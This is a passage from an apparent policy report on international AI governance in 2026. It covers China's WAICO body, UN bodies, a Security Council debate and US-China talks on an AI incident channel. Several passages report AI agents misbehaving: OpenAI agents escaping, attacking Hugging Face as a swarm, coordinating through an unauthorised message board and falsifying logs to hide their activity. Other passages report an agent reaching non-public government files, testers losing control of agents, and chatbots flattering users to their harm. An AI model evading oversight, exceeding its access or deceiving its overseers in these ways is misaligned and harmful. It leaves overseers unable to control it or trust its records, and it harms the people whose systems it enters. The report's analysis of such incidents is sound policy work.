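At the July conference Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year for well over 100 countries, which could help a small ministry with no AI specialists but cannot create a national workforce. Xi also announced cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. A plan from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also includes a promise of scientific "public goods" for the Global South.

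The most valuable part of the offer, open-weight models, does not depend on WAICO. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, which a government can adapt to a local language. It pays for computing but not for a licence, and its data can stay at home. Nobody can cut off its access, which became a selling point after Washington's June order against Anthropic's models. Capelouto found that the episode had strengthened other countries' interest in becoming technologically independent of the United States.

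Capelouto called the strategy "token diplomacy", after the small units of text that language models process. China built ports, railways and telecoms networks abroad under the Belt and Road Initiative, and it now also supplies AI, sometimes over those networks. At a UN technology conference in Geneva in early July, Chinese officials and executives met ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries in a side room to explain what open-source AI could do for their economies. Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business, compared AI to energy and said that having a choice was "very important" for the rest of the world. The heads of the leading American AI laboratories and Trump administration officials did not attend.

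WAICO also lets its members help write its first work programme and standards, whereas countries that join an established body usually accept rules that others have written. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July conference, thought Xi was betting on countries that cannot afford the best American models and countries tired of following rules made elsewhere. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, similarly argued that officials in Washington may dismiss Xi's lines about equality and cultural diversity, but that he was not addressing them and most countries have no frontier AI companies to protect.

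Some countries that have signed up to WAICO are also open to American technology. Cameroon is a founding member, but the director of its IT agency told Capelouto that its pilot model for civil servants runs on an IBM mainframe. In Tanzania, Chinese companies built the national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT commission, said "America leads the pack" in AI. He is developing a national model that local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American technology. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement three days after Capelouto's article came out.

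Several officials were also wary of Chinese models themselves, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Capelouto gave the example of an economic agency that studies semiconductors with an assistant based on DeepSeek and receives answers that reflect Beijing's position on Taiwan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, has pointed out that some Chinese models answer questions abroad that they would refuse in China. Sacks has also noted that users can change the restrictions in an open-weight model, but they have to notice a bias before they can correct it.

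### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference in person on 17 July, giving its keynote speech for the first time. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that governments should not stretch the idea of national security too far. Both remarks were clearly aimed at the United States. He also discussed the dangers of AI itself, which was more surprising.

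Rebecca Arcesati, who leads research on Chinese technology at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, noted in the DigiChina forum that Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) in his July speech. It was his first known mention of that risk specific to AI. He had used the idea in January at a closed study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, but about future technologies in general. The Chinese government had already endorsed warnings about human control at Bletchley Park, but now Xi himself was raising the risk, and at a public event.

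Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks of AI. Inherent risks come from the system itself, such as a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend, while secondary risks come from how people use it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their speeches, while Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system. Xi also asked for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency plans.

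Arcesati doubted that this was what Western researchers mean by concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The day before, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power.

In November 2026 that journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

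The essay is in some ways better evidence than the speech, because *Qiushi* is written largely for party officials and its content is less likely to reflect a wish to impress foreign guests. But the essay lacks the force of a regulation, and because it is about global governance, it also supports China's case for the institutions it is building.

### Safety, markets and political control

The best evidence of real concern about AI safety comes from Chinese researchers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) collects impressions from specialists, most of whom attended the conference. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, describes a growing division of labour. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, including OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of benchmarks. Institutes in Beijing study which risks to test for, including autonomous and catastrophic behaviour.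 One leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, heard several people propose, unprompted, an international standard for safety testing modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But contacts close to the regulators also told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Companies mostly treated it as a matter of following government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security, and officials have often used it for public order. Some developers argued that American chip controls left them with too little computing power for proper tests. That may be true, but anyone who wants more chips has a reason to make this argument.

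Schaefer put more weight on winning markets and followers. She described the popularity of Chinese open models as a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and WAICO as a way to bring the Global South onto it. Graylin's account of the companies' finances supports this. Because Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI services, foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Attention to safety also serves this commercial aim. Lu argued that Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while their own models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China has to show foreign governments that it shares their worries if it wants them to rely on its models.

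China's domestic rules show the desire for political control just as plainly. Regulators focus on whether AI-generated content complies with state rules and avoids sensitive subjects. Arcesati pointed out that "controllability", a long-standing theme of Chinese AI policy, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. At the conference, China's internet regulator published an initiative on AI agents with a section on respecting "diverse governance models". Such respect would also protect Beijing's own model from outside criticism. Costigan doubted that it would extend to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones.

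These motives can coexist, and they seem to shape different parts of China's policy. The search for markets and followers explains most of WAICO's purpose, and political control explains most of what Chinese regulators enforce. Concern about losing control of AI has reached research institutes, Xi's speeches and the party's main journal, but it has so far produced few duties for developers. Lu noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has no known legal power to demand a rival's model before release, and because it develops its own models, it would be judging its competitors. A law requiring developers to test for loss of control, enforced by an independent body, would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

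Graylin expected foreign negotiators to make little progress with Beijing on loss of control, and saw more promise in joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The later *Qiushi* essay suggests that the party is now more willing to discuss loss of control.

### Doubts about the organisation and the open models

Schaefer noted that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had not been very successful. She found this offer more attractive than most but wanted to see a wider range of countries sign before she believed in it. The nine that had joined by November were hardly a wide range. When China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade earlier, Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined as founders, partly because it would lend money and award contracts. WAICO has no comparable fund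 to attract rich countries.

Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by Capelouto, said China's AI diplomacy did not "have much substance" so far. A CEIAS contributor called it "more aspirational than impactful". Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, questioned whether WAICO should be judged mainly as a norm-setting body, since its purposes also include development and innovation. By her standard, it will succeed if it delivers training, computing power and useful projects, even if it never produces a rule on frontier AI.

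Graylin suggested that Western governments should seek observer status and help with testing standards, because staying away would leave the subject of AI capacity in poorer countries to China. He accepted that Beijing probably intends to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding, but he thought WAICO's actual programme was close enough to the UN's plans that the two could be linked. A US State Department spokesperson was less hopeful, telling Capelouto that China's promises of partnership usually "give way to dependency" on its infrastructure and poor technical standards.

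A more immediate doubt is whether Chinese companies will keep giving away their best models. Xi urged countries to seize the "rare, historic opportunity" of open source, but Schaefer argued that rising training costs give companies more reason to charge for frontier models, and that more capable models are more dangerous to release. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that the authorities had met with technology companies about limiting foreign access to advanced models and were considering tighter export controls on them. Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of losing know-how.

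The companies' leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. He thought they might not yet know of the plan, officials might disagree about it, or the restriction might be narrower than a general ban on open release. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, still intends to publish its weights. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, thinks a blanket ban is unlikely because since 2023 Beijing has mostly preferred narrow prohibitions that leave room for experimentation. She expects it to use risk tiers and testing before release instead.

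Washington also has some influence over the supply of Chinese models. Graylin found that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia chips that they reach through partners abroad. November's American rule on remote access targets this arrangement. If the supply of models stopped, countries would keep the ones they already had but lose the updates, and at the current pace of improvement, those models would soon be poor substitutes for the services they had hoped to replace.

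## The United Nations as a forum

WAICO and Pax Silica each include a few dozen countries. The United Nations has 193 member states, including the United States, China and almost every government the two countries are courting. Chinese diplomats call the UN the main channel for governing AI, although China built WAICO outside it. American officials are willing to discuss AI at the UN but reject any rules that might result.

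In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 company executives, officials and academics for one year. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body compared seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the OECD's AI principles. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

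Many more governments have taken part in the summits since Bletchley Park, and 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. But each summit's host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, while UN members keep their seats and votes regardless of who presides.

### What the UN can and cannot do

Every state has one vote in the General Assembly. Its resolutions on AI do not bind governments, but the Assembly can use them to create an institution, give it tasks and fix the dates of its meetings. The summit series has no equivalent mechanism, which is partly why nobody followed up the Seoul plan for risk thresholds. In 2024 the Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions, which mostly set out principles, and in 2025 it created two bodies.

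The fifteen-member Security Council can make decisions that every UN member must carry out, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto them. The Council acts through states, so it could get OpenAI or DeepSeek to test a model only by requiring governments to make them do it. It did something similar in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. All five permanent members supported that resolution, but they are far from similar agreement on AI.

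The UN is also slow. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months. At that rate, they would have doubled three to five times between the recommendation and the report. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

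### The scientific panel

The advisory body wanted a panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation for the UN, and a regular policy dialogue to draw on its findings. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, adopted that same month. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes many months of negotiations, led by Spain and Costa Rica, before the General Assembly passed a resolution by consensus in August 2025. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and excluded military uses of AI.

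Governments disagreed about who should choose the panel's experts. Many Western states wanted an independent, merit-based process, while many developing countries insisted that states had the right to shape the panel. Under the resolution, Guterres held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates from some 140 countries, and proposed 40 people, no more than two of whom could share a nationality. The General Assembly then appointed the members for three years. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

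The panel's appointment went to a recorded vote in February 2026 and passed 117 to 2, according to the Associated Press. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although six months earlier the United States had let the resolution creating it pass by consensus.

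In its preliminary report, the panel calculated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities, and it documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

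Much of the UN panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. But most of the world's governments voted for the panel's members, so they will find it harder to dismiss its findings as the work of a Western club.

In September 2026, as the General Assembly's new session opened, the panel published a brief on misalignment in AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief covered July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's escaped agents worked as a swarm and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The panel seems to have added the brief because of the attack, since the briefs that Tanner and colleagues listed in August were on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It published within about two months of the attack, which is fast for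 the UN. The brief gave governments without their own testers an account of a loss of control from a body they had helped appoint.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building as their top priority, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first.

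That difference matters because governments decide what the UN does. India's summit had shifted its focus towards access to AI five months earlier, and the UN's agenda is likely to change in the same way, even if nobody tries to remove safety from it.

Guterres asked governments for a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's scope. The United States had stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part. The US government later sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, warned against a race to the bottom.

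The meeting's main results were the panel's report, a set of proposals and a second session, due in New York in May 2027. It produced no rules, and governments had not designed it to. At a private Brookings discussion later in July, several participants called the outcome a glass half full. More than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would happen next.

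The Dialogue may not last. Its mandate covers only the New York session, while the panel's runs for three years. Guterres, who has promoted both, leaves office at the end of 2026. *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) argues that Washington is pulling the organisation apart by supporting some of its functions and letting others wither. Washington's vote against the panel suggests that it would let the UN's work on AI governance wither.

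### The Security Council debate of 23 September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. France used its turn as Security Council president that month to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, when China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and again in 2024 and 2025. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the 2026 meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

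France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* quoted an unnamed European diplomat who warned that "algorithms interacting with each other" might one day trigger a war. On the day of the meeting, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files.

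Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined by video. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked governments for three things:

- common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are;
- a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying AI incidents;
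- secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure can warn each other of new threats.

He added that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Amodei's requests went further in that they included verification. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their promises. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify governments of incidents affecting global security. He said Anthropic would host outside evaluators with access like a food inspector's.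 FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* asked who would appoint these inspectors, what they could see and who could enforce their conclusions. Without answers, the evaluators would still depend on the company's goodwill, as Britain's institute does.

Both men promised to slow down if safety required it, and Altman denied that competition prevented OpenAI from doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. These releases are a good reason for governments to want their own checks, though they do not prove that the men were insincere, since each company may have judged its new model safe.

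Bengio asked for stronger measures than either. He wanted independent evaluation, legal liability for developers and licences for frontier AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported this call. He was free to give his own opinion, but he spoke to the Council as co-chair of a panel that had declined in July to recommend policies. A government that already distrusted the panel could use his speech to argue that the panel had taken sides.

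Delangue worried about the concentration of power as well as accidents. He suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do, and he defended open-source models as a way to spread control. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery and fear.

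All four speakers wanted a common way of reporting AI incidents, although they disagreed about much else.

### How governments answered

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and compared AI to atomic energy, which governments also had to regulate to "avoid the worst". He argued that AI development must not outpace people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism to govern AI. A month earlier, he had described an AI "discipline" of tests before release, monitoring afterwards and information sharing between states after serious incidents, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

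Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, endorsed the executives' warnings and said governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. His three priorities were rigorous testing, government access to information about what companies are building, and stronger defences against misuse (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also called on the leading companies to honour their commitment to openness, three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's institute test it. Miliband wanted a single set of global principles and standards, but he planned to pursue it through Britain's G20 presidency, where there are far fewer governments to persuade than at the UN.

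China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN most warmly. He wanted it to be the main channel for governing AI, with more influence for developing countries, and called for an early global framework based on broad consensus. Like Xi in July, he distinguished the risks of AI itself from the risks of its use, and he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He wanted humans to keep the final say over military AI. He said AI should not become "a game for rich countries and rich people", according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech.

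Much of Fu's speech was about American policy, though he did not name the United States. He argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive groups that force others to take sides would split technical standards and create security dangers. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quoted his warning about powers seeking "digital hegemony". He also invited more countries to join WAICO. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reported that Fu made similar arguments in another Council debate, on settling disputes in an age of rapid technological change. None of these accounts mentions an offer to let foreign testers examine unreleased Chinese models, which would have been a larger concession than praising the UN.

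Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, echoed Trump's speech of the day before and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", MeriTalk reported. He accepted international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He cited domestic measures, including testing new models with their developers, coordinating repairs to software flaws and clarifying how existing law applies to harmful uses. He said other countries should likewise legislate for their own people, and the UN should help them by sharing good practice.

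His best argument was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". Most UN members could not judge whether a frontier model is safe, and a regulator answerable to all of them might well make poor decisions. But the scientific panel exists to give those governments some of that understanding, and the United States voted against it. National rules also have limits. Australia had just discovered that none of its laws governed how an American company contained its agents during tests in the United States. American regulation therefore matters most if national regulation is to protect other countries.

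Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said any international dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's summary of the debate. Denmark supported global governance and regulation of large technology companies. Latvia suggested that the Council form an informal group of experts, and Greece warned it not to take over the work of technical standards bodies. The EU, the only major power with a binding law on frontier models, did not speak.

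The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Two of the five permanent members had rejected global controls, and either could veto a binding resolution.

### Whether universal membership helps

Supporters of the UN argue that rules for a technology that affects everyone need everyone's consent. When Guterres launched the Dialogue, he said that every country would have "a seat at the table of AI" for the first time. Broad participation also matters in practice, because a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be weak if dozens of countries remained outside it. Governments are also more likely to enforce a rule if they helped write it.

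Critics reply that each additional government can weaken the text. CSIS described the 2025 resolution as a "minimum common denominator" result. The resolution excluded military uses, and the bodies it created can study and discuss AI but cannot regulate it. These concessions secured consensus in August 2025, but the United States publicly rejected global governance the following month and voted against the panel's members the following February.

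The critics' argument also has a limit, because a government can dilute a text only if the others insist on unanimity, and in February the Assembly outvoted the United States. Seeking consensus gives opponents more power than the Assembly's rules do, and Russia's demand for consensus in any dialogue would make that power permanent. Still, outvoting the United States does not give the Assembly power over American companies, so scientists appointed without American consent cannot compel those companies to answer their questions.

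The UN's universal membership seems most useful for work that needs many participants and little coercion, such as defining and reporting AI incidents and banning the worst misuse. It helps much less with slowing or inspecting the development of frontier models, because only a few governments have authority over the companies that build them, and those governments can refuse to cooperate. Proposals for an agency to verify limits on development face the same obstacle.

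One participant in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new rules. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. The day after the Security Council debate, Trump received Xi at the White House, with an agenda that included a system for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

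## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In September they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, which is probably the most practical step the two countries have taken together on AI safety. When they met again in November, officials had still not settled how the channel would work.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

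Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* described the meeting as the first formal talks on AI between the two countries. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint text. No second round followed under Biden.

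After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point. China had never said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), an NPR report carried by KIOS. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step.

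Both governments probably gave up little by making the statement, and it included no way to verify compliance. Its strength is that both published it. At the same meeting, Xi attacked the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning tight export controls on a limited set of technologies.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

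Officials returned to the idea on 20 September, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reported that Beijing had not endorsed the proposal at that point. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, which does not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

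On 24 September, the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, referring to the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted Trump's position with Xi's remarks and with Bessent's talks.

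Both governments then published lists of what the summit had achieved. The White House list, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which contains the same two items but calls the technology AI. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

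The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The term itself matters little, but the episode shows that one government can announce an agreement the other has not fully accepted.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who approved a long list of targets chosen by AI would satisfy the second version, even though software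 had made most of the individual choices.

The Chinese readout of the meeting, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains no agreement on military decisions. According to the readout, Xi wanted closer coordination against the "security risks" of AI and wanted AI to remain under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translated the same phrase as "safety risks", since the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. The readout also says Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence".

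Beijing has not confirmed that Xi agreed to Bessent's version, though it may not object, since its UN ambassador had asked in September for humans to keep the final say over military AI. The declaration that the two leaders signed that day with Vladimir Putin, reproduced in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" but did not mention AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

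| Meeting | Both governments put in writing | One side alone reported | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | Each side's complaints about the other | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | | A statement of principle, with no mechanism |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal AI dialogue | | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US: Xi accepted the term "super intelligence" | One round of dialogue, by China's count; no start date for the channel |
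| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on AI in the declaration with Russia | US: humans must take part in major military decisions | No published mechanism |

Xi intends to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December, where he would meet Trump for the fourth time in 2026. If China issued a text there that repeated Bessent's version, what is now an American report would become a shared commitment.

### How the incident channel might work

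The governments have agreed that there will be a channel and very little else. In September they had not defined which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting the Brazilian magazine Veja, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, still expected the details in the following days. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what such a system would need. Their answers suggest four steps, none of which the governments have announced as terms:

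1. **A company reports to its own government.** Paul Triolo, the technology analyst, said both countries would first need rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents.
2. **That government decides whether the incident is serious enough to pass on.** Triolo's likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings set the bar higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents in research.
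3. **Officials contact their counterparts.** Triolo expected dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes or at new regulators. Sisson thought that the presidents should hear quickly of anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.
4. **The other side replies.** Neither government has promised to answer within a set time, hand over records or help stop the system.

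The third step is harder for China, which has no single testing institute to take the call. The difficulty on the American side is that the Treasury led the negotiations, but the government's testers work for the Commerce Department.

The channel's usefulness would depend on the fourth step. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack, whether the agents were still running and what else they had reached. A useful reply would probably have to go beyond an acknowledgement and include the agents' activity logs and proof that the company had shut them down.

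Some incidents would not fit a two-country arrangement. When Britain's institute lost control of AI agents during a test in 2026, the model was American but the testers worked for the British government. A criminal in a third country could also run a Chinese open-weight model on rented computers without Beijing knowing.

### What the 1963 hotline had

Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* compared the proposed hotline to a red telephone. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They reserved it for emergencies but did not define the word, and hardly needed to, because both knew the danger was a nuclear attack. Only governments owned nuclear weapons, and each side could watch for an attack with radar and other means.

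During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. In an early use of the Washington-Moscow hotline, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leadership that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces could check this by watching the aircraft.

The September plan serves a similar purpose. Tom's Hardware suggested that one government could warn the other when one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack. The receiving government would have far less evidence to check the warning against. An intrusion by an AI agent can look like ordinary hacking, and the company responsible may not notice it at first. In the July attack on Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported. A government that had ordered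 an attack would also have a strong reason to call it an accident.

A direct telephone line is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two governments already had a defence telephone link.

One advantage of the AI channel over the hotline is that the two sides could practise on minor incidents, since AI incidents are far more frequent than nuclear crises. If each side reported accidents that the other could confirm independently, both would have some reason to believe a message about a serious one. This would work only if they set the reporting threshold low enough to exchange reports regularly.

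### Why both governments like this track

Direct talks let Trump negotiate with Xi without accepting an international body's votes, secretariat or court. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and a day later he said that the United States and China could set up safeguards together. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he called the two countries the only leading players and said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, a Beijing trade scholar, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

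China officially prefers the UN, but direct talks put it on an equal footing with the US, which no exclusive Western group would do. The talks also give Xi a way around the parts of the US government that want tougher controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further restrictions. Roytburg observed that Xi can also present himself as the more responsible of the two leaders on AI.

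Direct talks also have practical advantages over the UN and the summit series, because the two governments have authority over most frontier developers and can discuss in private what they would not tell 193 states. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would fill a gap, since China is outside the network of testing institutes. Methods are also easier to compare than results, because a government can explain how it tests for hacking ability without revealing its best model's score.

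### Chips and suspicion

Xi made looser American chip controls one of his main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had already said that the controls were not part of the AI talks, Khaama Press reported. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

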